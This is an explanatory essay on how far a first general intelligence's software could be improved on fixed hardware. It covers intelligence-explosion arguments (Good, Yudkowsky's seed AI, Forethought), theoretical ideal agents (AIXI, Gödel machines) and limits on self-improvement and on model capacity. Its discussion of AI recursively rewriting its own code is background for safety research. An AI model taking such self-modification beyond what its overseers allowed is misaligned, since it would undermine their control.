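# How Far the Code of a General Intelligence Could Be Improved, and How Intelligent the Best Version Would Be

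## The two questions and the terms they need

In AI, a general intelligence is a system that can learn and do most kinds of intellectual work, including AI research. The first such program will probably not be the best one its hardware could run. Its builders will have stopped at a design that works, and much of its computation may be waste. The open questions are how much is waste and what a program without that waste could do. They matter because the first general intelligence could help write its replacements.

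Suppose a company trains a program for three months on a data centre of 10,000 AI chips. The finished program does research about as well as a competent human scientist, and each running copy needs 100 chips, so the data centre can run 100 copies at once. The best program that anyone could ever write for those chips might do the same work with a thousandth of the computation, in both training and running. The data centre could then run 100,000 copies of the same quality, and training a new version would take a little over two hours. The engineers could instead keep to 100 copies and use all the saved computation to make each one more capable. It is much harder to predict how capable those copies would be. They might be only somewhat better scientists, or they might think in ways that no human scientist could follow.

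The first program in this example is a minimum-viable system, meaning the first one that works well enough as a general intelligence to help improve its successors. The efficient limit is the best performance that any program could get from the same hardware, and a system's headroom is the distance between its performance and that limit. The first question is how large the headroom is, meaning how much shorter and faster the program could become and how much less compute it could need for training. The second question is how capable the best version would be.

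### Why neither answer settles the other

A program with a lot of headroom may not have a very intelligent successor. Headroom measures how much less computing power better code would need, and the benefit of that reduction depends on the task. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) pointed out that exponentially more computing power lets a chess program search only linearly further ahead, and apparently raises its rating only linearly too. If research resembles chess in this respect, a millionfold reduction in the computing power needed would produce a scientist only modestly better than the first one. Yudkowsky describes a world of this kind, without endorsing it, in which engineers can build machines equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them get only logarithmically more done than one.

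A modest gain in efficiency could also carry a system across a threshold in what it can do. Suppose the first program is already within a factor of three of the efficient limit, and closing the gap would cut its error rate to a third. On a project of 10,000 steps, each of which must go right, a system that errs once in 1,000 steps completes about one attempt in 22,000, while one that errs once in 3,000 steps completes about one in 28. The example is artificial, since a real researcher goes back and corrects mistakes, but a real system might cross a threshold in a similar way.

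If the headroom and the gain in capability are both large, the data centre ends up with a system far more capable than human scientists, with no new chips. If both are small, the first program is already close to the best that hardware can run, and further progress requires more or better chips.

The answers to the two questions are partly linked. If the code cannot be improved, the best version is the one already running. But even if each copy becomes only slightly more able, the data centre could get much more done, because engineers can use more efficient code to run more copies. A hundred thousand competent scientists may well manage things that a hundred cannot, though how far numbers can make up for ability is disputed.

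### Programs, weights and computation

A modern AI system has two different parts, a program and a set of weights. Weights, also called parameters, are adjustable numbers that start out random. Karpathy's *microgpt* is a very small example. Its program is a file of 200 lines of Python that trains and runs a GPT, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, and its model has 4,192 weights.

Training is the process that sets the weights. In each round, the program takes a name from a list of about 32,000, predicts each letter from the letters before it, and computes the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. Over 1,000 rounds, the loss falls from about 3.3, which is what random guessing among 27 symbols gives, to about 2.37. To run the model, the program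 keeps the weights fixed, predicts a letter, adds it to the text and predicts the next. This produces invented names such as "karia" and "vialan".

Everything the system has learned about names is stored in the weights. Large commercial models have the same division between code and weights, with hundreds of billions of weights. An engineer who improves the code of such a model usually has to train new weights before the improvement helps, and training accounts for much of the expense.

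Computation is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per weight for each piece of text, so Karpathy's model needs several thousand to produce a letter. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.6 billion weights, nearly 400,000 times as many as Karpathy's model. Numbers this far apart are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million, and these two models differ by a little over five and a half.

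Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gain of the software that uses it, which puts hardware and software on one scale. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips as fast as possible, is a small example. Karpathy's code of early 2024 took the equivalent of 45 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and successive contestants cut the time to 2 minutes 20 seconds, a factor of about 19. For this one task, eight chips running the new code are equivalent to about 150 running the old code, so effective compute has risen by 1.3 orders of magnitude on the same hardware.

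The contest measures time, however, rather than FLOP. One of the improvements was to do part of the arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, which lets the chip do more operations per second. The gain would be smaller if it were measured in operations.

### Four things that "efficient" can mean

Karpathy writes of the 200-line program that "Everything else is just efficiency." He means speed, but the program is already very efficient in code length. A system that learns can be efficient in at least four ways: its code can be short, the trained model can run fast, training can take little computation, or the model can learn from little data. Improving one of these often makes another worse.

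Short code tends to be slow. Karpathy's program handles one number at a time, and he notes that a graphics chip does the same mathematics on millions of numbers in parallel and runs orders of magnitude faster. Getting that speed takes large software libraries and routines written for particular chips. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reports that Karpathy's nanochat, a small but usable chatbot that costs about $100 to train, has around 8,000 lines of code. Some of those lines provide features such as a web page for chatting, so speed explains only part of the fortyfold difference in length between the two programs.

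Minimizing the cost of training a model and minimizing the cost of running it also require different choices. A developer with a fixed training budget gets the lowest loss by balancing the size of the model against the amount of text. The standard recipe uses about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each weight. But a company that will serve a model to millions of people cares more about the cost of running it. It will train a smaller model for far longer than the recipe advises, with as many as 2,000 tokens per weight according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Each answer then costs less, but reaching that level of ability takes more computation and much more text.

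The main experiments of Kim and colleagues instead test how far more computation can make up for limited data. They used only 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on computation. With ordinary methods, repeating the text too many times or making the model too large worsened predictions, because the model fitted the peculiarities of its training text. Penalising large weights about 30 times more heavily than usual improved the results, and training several models independently and averaging their predictions improved them further. Kim and colleagues estimate that, in the limit of infinitely many infinitely large models, the combined method would match the ordinary one trained on 5.17 times as much data. That figure is extrapolated from models of at most 1.4 billion weights, and approaching it would take a great deal of computation.

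Some of the compute can be saved. When the same researchers trained one small model to imitate a group of eight, it kept 83% of the group's advantage at an eighth of the size. The small model needs little data and takes little compute to run, but producing it still requires training the eight models first.

These trade-offs don't always hold. A better method can make a badly written program shorter and faster while also reducing the resources needed to train it. The trade-offs become harder to avoid as a program nears the efficient limit, where by definition improving one kind of efficiency means losing some of another. The limit is therefore better thought of as a frontier with many points than as a single best program, and an estimate of headroom means little unless its author says which kind of efficiency it measures.

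### From Good's machine to returns on reinvestment

Before any of this software existed, I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described how machines might improve machines. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make." He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

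Good's argument supports the first step, in which a machine better than people at designing machines could design something better than people could. It does not establish how many more steps would follow or how large each would be. Good also had no reason to separate better programs from better hardware, since a new machine might involve both. J. Storrs Hall pointed out a related gap in 2007. If people can build an artificial mind equal to their own, that mind can presumably build another equal to itself, but it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit.

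The software version of the argument owes much to Yudkowsky. In *Re: AI*, a mailing-list post, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI", which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself, use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached either the intelligence needed to create "rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology, or "the limits of available hardware". The hardware limit is in effect the efficient limit, and he did not estimate how far away it was.

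The definition fits today's systems imperfectly. A seed AI improves by editing its code, but a neural network's knowledge is stored in weights that nobody wrote. According to the entry on recursive self-improvement at LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, the process would be harder for neural networks than for programs designed for it. Neural networks can still take part by writing better training code and using it to train a successor, but producing the successor's weights takes computation.

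In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky made the argument quantitative by asking how much additional intellectual work an AI gets back when it invests its intellectual work in improving AI. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and compared it to the multiplication factor k in a nuclear reactor, which is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1, and small differences in k matter. At a k of 1.0006, the first reactor doubled its output every two minutes, and it took that long partly because some of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

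Yudkowsky sketched three possibilities. In an "intelligence fizzle", w units of work improve performance by only log(w). A million units of work first yield a gain of about 14 units, and reinvesting those 14 raises the gain by only about one part in a million, so the process stops almost at once. In an "intelligence combustion", which he associates with the economist Robin Hanson, AI gradually speeds up a world economy in which no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are well above the critical level. He drew on the history of human evolution to support this view. The paper leaves open which of the three is right.

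### What changes when the hardware is fixed

Self-improvement stops when it runs out of headroom, just as a reactor with k above 1 stops when it runs out of fuel. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, treated limits on computation as a restriction on the whole process. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, separates three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip design, or produces more chips, and measures the headroom in each in orders of magnitude of effective compute. Only the software loop can run on fixed hardware. It is also likely to be the fastest, because new software doesn't require a new factory.

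Forethought observes that simple models of an intelligence explosion let progress run to infinity, but real progress will level off somewhere. If the software of the first general intelligence has one order of magnitude of headroom, recursive self-improvement on its original hardware ends after a little over three doublings of efficiency, however fast they come. Forethought's rough guess for software is twelve orders of magnitude, which leaves room for about forty doublings.

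The time the doublings take depends partly on how the engineers use them. In the data centre described above, the first program took three months to train. If its successors stay equally capable and each needs half the computation of the last, ten generations of retraining take under three months in total. If the engineers use every gain to train a more capable model, each training run still lasts three months, and ten generations take two and a half years. Both totals leave out the time needed to find each improvement. That time may grow as the easy improvements run out, and the experiments need the same chips as the training runs.

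AI agents already do a little of this work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noted that by April 2026 the speedrun's public history credited four recent contributions to AI agents. METR also cautions that the agents' training data may have included relevant ideas, so the four contributions are weak evidence that AI can find new improvements unaided. Developers of large systems sometimes adopt contestants' ideas. The makers of GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, for example, adopted Muon, a speedrun method for adjusting weights.

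## The shortest and the fastest possible programs in theory

Theorists asked what the best possible program would look like long before anyone could measure how much computation a language model wastes. They usually began by ignoring all limits on computing time. This makes the ideal easy to define, but it is hard to find out how close a real computer could come to it.

### Predicting with every program at once

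The theory measures code by description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a million ones has a very short description, since one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The choice of programming language matters little, because a translator of fixed length can turn programs in one language into programs in another.

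In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff used the same idea to define an ideal method of prediction, Solomonoff induction. The method considers every program whose output starts with the data seen so far. Each program gets a weight of 2^−l, where l is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a symbol coming next is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs that print it next. Suppose the data are 010101010101, and only two programs fit. One has 20 bits and alternates 0 and 1 forever, while the other has 32 bits and prints those twelve symbols followed by endless ones. The shorter program has 4,096 times the weight, so the method predicts a 0 with a probability of about 99.98%. If some program generates the data, the predictions converge on the right ones, and the total error stays below a limit set by that program's length.

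In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting. In each cycle, his ideal agent, AIXI, takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. To choose the action, it considers every program that could be its environment, which means every program that would have answered its past actions with exactly the observations and rewards it received. It gives each such program q the weight 2^−l(q), where l(q) is the program's length in bits. It scores every possible plan p by adding up 2^−l(q) × V(p, q) over these programs, where V(p, q) is the total reward that the plan would collect in environment q up to some horizon. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest score.

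That is nearly the whole definition. It is short because "every program" is easy to write, but no computer can go through every program. There are infinitely many, and some run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell those apart from programs that are merely slow. A computer could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but no one could ever be sure that the guesses had settled, and Hutter describes the convergence as extremely slow.

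AIXI is also efficient with data but hopelessly inefficient with computation. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher that is secure because it is hard to find the two prime factors of a large number. A short program can break the cipher by finding the factors and then decrypting the message, so AIXI needs very little experience to learn it. That program is extremely slow, but AIXI's definition ignores running time.

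Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In 2015, however, he and Jan Leike showed that such claims depend on which reference computer is used to define program length. By one of the criteria Hutter had used, every agent counts as optimal. AIXI is therefore a poor candidate for a fixed upper limit on intelligence, though it remains a useful definition of what an agent could do with unlimited computation.

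### What a time limit costs

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) had already described a version that a computer could run in principle. This version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits and stops each one after t steps per cycle. Before it acts, it generates every proof up to a chosen length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their expected reward. In each cycle it runs all of these programs and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate.

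There are about 2^l programs to run, so each cycle takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 100 bits, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word, and t is a million steps, one cycle takes about 1.3 × 10^36 steps. If each of the 10,000 chips in the data centre described earlier performs 10^15 operations a second, the data centre would take about four billion years to choose one action. A program of 100 bits is also far too short for a useful agent. Karpathy's 200-line program, at an assumed 40 characters a line, is 64,000 bits long, and 2^64,000 has more than 19,000 digits.

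The preparation takes even longer, because checking every proof of up to m bits requires on the order of m² × 2^m steps, and a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. AIXItl is an extreme case of short code that runs slowly. Its own code is tiny because its length grows only with the logarithm of the limits it is given.

AIXItl is guaranteed to do at least as well as any program within its limits, but only if that program can justify its choices with a provable estimate of reward. Hutter concedes that some programs might choose well but take unreasonably long to justify their choices. A trained neural network comes with no such proof, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that AIXItl would match one.

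### Searching for the fastest program

AIXItl runs all its candidates in full, every cycle. Leonid Levin had published a search that needs less computation in 1973, for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number, where multiplying the factors confirms the answer. Levin search runs all programs side by side, gives each program of l bits a share 2^−l of the computing time, checks every output, and stops at the first correct answer. If some program of l bits would solve the problem in T steps, checking included, the search takes at most 2^l × T steps. For a 40-bit program that needs one second, that limit is about 35,000 years.

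The multiplier 2^l doesn't depend on the size of the number being factored, so in big-O notation, which ignores constant multipliers, Levin search is as fast as the best program. Researchers have used versions of it on some difficult machine-learning problems, but they had to take care to keep the programs short.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, removed the large multiplying factor. His algorithm starts from any correct program or exact specification, however slow, and looks for a faster equivalent. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) identifies the main idea as searching through proofs instead of programs. Three processes share the computer:

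- One, with 10% of the time, lists all proofs in order and picks out those showing that some program p gives the same answers as the original within a stated time limit.
- Another, also with 10%, calculates these time limits for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest.
- The last, with 80%, runs the current favourite, restarting it with twice as many steps whenever it fails to finish.

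The total running time is at most 5t + ds + c, where t is the proven time limit of any program p that the proofs cover, s is the time needed to calculate that limit, and d and c are constants that depend on p but not on the input. The factor of 5 comes from the third process, whose repeated restarts take at most 4t. Because this process gets only four-fifths of the computer's time, 4t becomes 5t.

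Hutter illustrates the result with the multiplication of two n-by-n tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps, and a known faster method takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. Nobody knows whether a method with about n² log n steps exists. If one does, and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's algorithm already multiplies large enough tables within a factor of five of its speed, even though nobody has discovered it.

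"Large enough" depends on the constant c, which is about 40 × 2^(m+1) × m², where m is the length in bits of the proof that the fast program is correct. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, c is about 10^309 steps. The data centre performs about 3 × 10^26 steps in a year. Hutter's algorithm therefore beats an existing program only on inputs for which that program would need more than 10^309 steps, and proofs about useful programs are much longer than 125 characters. The algorithm can save its place in the list of proofs, so it has to do this search only once, but no one could ever finish it. Hutter suggests that better theorem-provers could shrink the constants.

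If Hutter's algorithm is given the shortest program that provably computes some function as its specification, the combination is longer by only a fixed amount and runs about as fast as the fastest provable program on large inputs. In this sense one program is both the fastest and nearly the shortest. At any practical size, however, the constant c outweighs everything else, so this result doesn't contradict the rule that short code tends to be slow. Hutter asks whether the search for programs that are fastest in the limit generally leads to programs that are slow in practice. His examples suggest that it does, though he allows that researchers may not have done well enough yet.

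### Whether a best program exists

Hutter's algorithm competes only with programs that have proofs, and the restriction is necessary. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. His speedup theorem allows any size of speedup to be chosen in advance, such as from T steps to the square root of T, which would reduce a million steps to a thousand. There is then a problem for which every program that solves it can be replaced by another that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. The replacement can itself be replaced by a faster program, without end. No program can generate the whole sequence of improvements, and the faster programs are also longer.

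Blum's theorem does not show that a self-improving system could go on speeding itself up forever. Blum constructed his problems to have no fastest program, and no one has shown that ordinary intellectual work resembles them. The theorem also concerns unlimited inputs and programs of unlimited length. A data centre has a finite memory, so only finitely many programs fit in it, and at least one of them must score highest on any fixed list of tasks. Finding that program by trying them all is infeasible, because a single megabyte of memory can hold 2^8,000,000 different programs.

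A shortest program, unlike a fastest one, always exists, but no general method can find it. Suppose a program could calculate the description length of any string. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose description length exceeds a million bits. That program might be a few thousand bits long, yet it would have printed a string that no program of under a million bits can produce, so no program can calculate the description length of every string. A computer can still keep running shorter programs and record each one that prints a given string. The record improves over time, but some shorter program may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever finish.

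Identifying the shortest program is even harder when the program must answer many different questions, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always give the same answers. An engineer can show that a program is too long by writing a shorter one, but usually can't prove that a program is as short as possible. Successful attempts to shorten code therefore give a lower bound on how much it can be shortened, and a failed attempt is weak evidence that it can't be shortened further.

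Yampolskiy suggests that self-improving systems would all converge on the same design from any starting point, a practical variant of AIXI with the shortest possible code. He adds that they would not converge if intelligence has no upper limit, if several equally short programs reach the maximum, or if the systems specialise in different environments. The trade-offs between code length, speed and training cost are another reason to doubt convergence, since systems that value these differently would stop at different points on the frontier.

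### What a program can prove about its own rewrites

Hutter's algorithm never changes its own code, so it can't remove the huge constants built into it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary method for working on its tasks and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, the assumptions about its environment, and the measure of success, which takes into account the computation used.

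The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. The machine adopts a rewrite only when it has proved that switching now gives a higher expected score than keeping its current code and continuing to search. That alternative includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so the comparison already accounts for every later candidate. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite that passes is the best one available, given the axioms and the initial search method, and that the machine cannot get stuck on a small improvement that blocks a larger one. This holds only if the axioms are consistent.

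Some rewrites should be easy to prove useful, such as Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The machine only has to show that the time saved over its lifetime exceeds the short time needed to make the change, so it need not calculate its expected score with or without the change. A machine that starts out with AIXItl might also prove that it should abandon the enormous preparation phase, if it has an axiom that pressing a lever brings a steady reward.

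Other rewrites would help but cannot be proved to help. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and these may include statements that a particular rewrite is useful. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide any nontrivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. A real machine also has limited time and memory for finding proofs. Yampolskiy also mentions Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of axioms cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A machine therefore cannot prove in general that the proofs of a successor with the same axioms are trustworthy.

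Schmidhuber is not troubled by these limits, because he thinks people cannot do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. This seems wrong about engineering. The contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun did not prove that their changes would help. They timed the new code and checked that the model still reached the required loss. A self-improving system could do the same, though it might sometimes adopt a change that makes it worse at tasks it did not test. The theorems limit what such a system can be certain of, but we can learn little from them about how much it can improve by experiment.

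### Why strong predictors must be complex

Solomonoff's method is simple and handles any computable sequence, but no computer can run it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether an equally simple method could run on a computer and still be very general. He says a predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it predicts every symbol correctly.

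His negative answer rests on a short argument. For any predictor, one can build a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's prediction, so the predictor is always wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor with a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails completely on some simple sequence. A predictor that can learn every sequence with a description length of up to n bits must itself be roughly n bits long or longer. Legg also showed that predictors only slightly longer than n bits can learn all these sequences, so the bound is nearly exact.

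The result probably does not set a practical minimum on the size of a general intelligence, because Legg also proved that one small, fixed program can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute for all large enough n. The sequences that only a complex predictor can learn take so many steps to generate that they are practically impossible to compute, and an agent is unlikely to need them. The small program is simple but slow. After n symbols it tries every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. At 50 symbols this comes to about 5 × 10^30 steps, which would take the data centre some 16,000 years.

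Legg notes that his argument also works for measures of complexity that count computing time, because reversing a prediction takes almost no computation. A small, fast predictor will fail on some sequence that a program nearly as small and fast can generate. So no program limited in size and running time is best at every task within those limits. Whether this matters for a real system depends on how often it meets sequences designed to defeat it. Language and weather are not designed to do so, but a human or machine opponent might produce sequences that are.

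The paper's second result bears on Gödel machines. For any consistent set of axioms, there is a limit such that, for any n above it, the axioms cannot prove that a particular program learns all sequences of complexity up to n bits. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it describes. That program would be much shorter than n bits, which is a contradiction because the predictor cannot be produced by a program that short. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms and computer the limit is around 1,000 bits, the length of a short sentence. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

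### How much a sealed program can gain

An argument from description length seems to cast doubt on whether self-improvement is possible. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Matt Mahoney (2008) asked for a formal model of recursive self-improvement in which agents must work out how to improve without outside information, and then wrote one. In his model, as Yampolskiy reports it, a program with a numerical goal outputs a successor that scores higher on that goal, the successor outputs another, and so on. Mahoney proved that the description length of the nth version grows only with the logarithm of n.

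The nth version of a self-improving program can be specified by the first version, the number n, and an instruction to run the chain of improvements that far. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so a million generations of self-improvement can add about 20 bits of description length, and a billion generations about 30. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that very little gain in knowledge would be possible in practice.

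Hutter points out that perfect chess is trivial with unlimited computation. A short program can contain the rules and an instruction to follow every line of play to its end, then work backwards to the best move. Given enough time, it could print a table of the best move in every legal position, of which there are more than 10^40. The table's description length is at most that of the short program plus a few bits for the instructions to print it. By Mahoney's measure, a program that began with the rules and ended with the table would therefore have gained almost nothing. Yet nobody knows what the table would contain, or even whether perfect play leads to a draw. With the finished table, the program would play better than any person or machine and could choose each move at once.

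So the bound does not limit ability. It counts only information that does not follow from the starting code, and treats the rest as already known, however much computation it takes to work out. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, has nearly the same description length after one game as after ten million, if its random choices come from a fixed formula, but it is far stronger after ten million. The chess reply is less helpful when computation is limited, since no foreseeable hardware could compute the full table. Description length does not measure how much ability a program can extract from its own code with a practical amount of computation.

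Yudkowsky makes a broader version of this reply in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagines a program of about 400 bits that simulates a universe in which life evolves and eventually builds a vast civilisation. The civilisation as a whole has a description length of about 400 bits, far less than that of a single human brain, but it would be far more capable. Adding "a bucket of random bits" to a system, meanwhile, raises its description length without making it any better at mathematics. He accepts that a mind sealed off from the outside world has limits, since there are short programs whose behaviour even that civilisation could not predict, but he doubts that seeing the outside world would remove those limits.

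The argument keeps reappearing in other forms. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* answers a version from Twitter, and a commenter on the post reduces it to the claim that a machine can build only machines it could already simulate, so building them gains nothing. Yampolskiy offers a similar proof, in which a program that can produce a more intelligent successor must already have been that intelligent. This would be a fair point if time were unlimited, but on real hardware the new machine may do in an hour what the old one would need a century to simulate, and that difference in speed is most of what people mean by improvement.

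In a message soon afterwards, Mahoney agreed that his model had another weakness. Its definitions do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from any program whose output would improve if it ran longer. He wanted to reserve the term for systems that use only the information they had at the start, and asked how to express that formally.

The bound does apply to facts that reasoning alone cannot supply. A program could in theory work out the best chess moves from the rules, but nothing in its code determines the street plan of Lisbon, so without outside information it could not work out the plan in any number of generations. AI developers have no reason to cut their systems off from such information. Their models learn from text that people wrote about the world, and a model that helps design its successor can run experiments and measure the results.

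## How small a capable system can be made

The information a program has to get from outside usually takes up far more space than the program itself. Karpathy's 200-line program is about 64,000 bits long, and nanochat, counted the same way, is about 2.6 million. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights, which take up about 32 gigabytes, or 256 billion bits. The code that trains such a model across many machines is longer than nanochat, but it would have to be about 100,000 times as long as nanochat to match the weights.

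| | Approximate size in bits |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's 200-line program | 64,000 |
| nanochat | 2.6 million |
| The human genome | 6 billion |
| The weights of an 8-billion-weight model | 256 billion |
| The connections of the human cortex, listed one by one | at least 10^15 |

The size of the smallest capable system depends on how short a good learning program can be and how much it must learn before it is useful.

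### What the genome can hold

The human genome sets an upper limit on how complicated a general learning program has to be. It has about 3 billion letters, each with four possible values, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The genome contains the instructions for building whatever learning algorithm the brain uses. A general intelligence can therefore grow from a description about a fortieth the size of those 8 billion weights.

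The part that matters for learning is probably much smaller, because the genome also encodes other organs, such as the liver, and most of it appears to have no function. But even a tenth of the genome has room for the equivalent of nearly two million lines of code, so the brain's algorithm could be far more complicated than nanochat and still fit. Cells also read the genome with machinery inherited from the mother's egg, and chemistry does part of the construction. A programmer would have to write out whatever part of this matters to learning, so the equivalent program might be longer than the genetic instructions.

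The neuroscientist Anthony Zador draws a different lesson from the same numbers. Listing the connections of the cortex would take over 100,000 times as many bits as the genome has, so the genome can hold only rules for wiring, a constraint Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck". He argues that young animals learn quickly because these rules give them a highly structured brain at birth, and that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than clever learning. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where he works, quotes him as wondering whether the genome's limited capacity is "the very thing that makes us so smart".

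Zador, Alexei Koulakov and their colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They compressed the weights of standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the rebuilt networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own. They suggest that the bottleneck favours simple circuits that adapt easily to new tasks. If this is right, part of the genome holds information about the world that accumulated over hundreds of millions of years of evolution. A short learning program without that information might need much more experience to reach the same level.

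### Byrnes's simple core

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, puts more weight on learning. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has found yet and which language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. The genome that describes it is small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people with the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that one fairly short algorithm is enough for all of them.

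A system built this way could start out knowing very little. Byrnes takes general intelligence to mean the ability to work out things one does not already know. His example is a superintelligent system that has never come across cryptocurrency. After a day of reading about it and experimenting with the code, the system would understand cryptocurrency better than any human expert.

A short algorithm may still take decades to find. A commenter on Byrnes's post points out that the core of modern language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet took many years of research to develop. Similarly, Karpathy's program is only 200 lines long, but the method it uses to adjust weights became well known in 1986, and the kind of network it trains dates from 2017.

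Byrnes accepts that simple ideas can be hard to discover. One of his examples is causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. More controversially, he guesses that getting from the first impressive results of the new approach to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work. The commenter expects weaker and less efficient versions to come first, and thinks improving them will take a while. Evolution gives the commenter's view some support, since it works through small changes that mostly have to be useful one at a time. That suggests an algorithm with many parts, though a few of them may account for most of its capability.

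### Why facts take up room

Skills compress well because one rule covers many cases. A program that can multiply doesn't need a table of products. Facts are harder to compress because most of them do not follow from anything else. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) gives the example of an institution's founding year. A year known only to lie between 1500 and 2025 has about 500 possible values, so storing the right one takes about 9 bits, however good the code is.

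Researchers measure how much a model can store by training it on invented facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated up to 20 million fictional people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, so a model could not guess the details. Each person's details, excluding the name, contain about 47.6 bits of information, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), or about 950 million bits for all 20 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of many sizes on sentences about these people and used each model's predictions to calculate how much it must have stored. After enough training, models from three families held about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, storing the details of all 20 million people takes about 480 million weights.

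The models had to encounter each fact about 1,000 times to reach 2 bits, and reached only 1 bit after 100 encounters. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, they stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Marking the useful passages, for example with the name of the website they came from, raised this to half.

Morris and colleagues found a similar figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, by training models on random strings. Using 32 bits instead of 16 for each weight raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the extra 16 bits stored almost nothing. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* tested whether a model could store more by running the same layers several times. Looping helped models use the facts they had stored, but did not let them store more.

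Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest model that could recall every fact in a random set. They tuned its training much more carefully than earlier researchers had and allowed up to 40,000 encounters with each fact. The limit still held. Counting all the weights, the models for the six largest sets stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight, and the figure levelled off as the sets grew. The number of facts a model could hold did grow exponentially with the width of the network, but every person or place in the set also needed its own row in the table that turns words into numbers. For the largest set, of 49,920 facts, that table contained 99% of the weights. The models did save space when the facts had a pattern they could use, such as that if A is a sibling of B, then B is a sibling of A.

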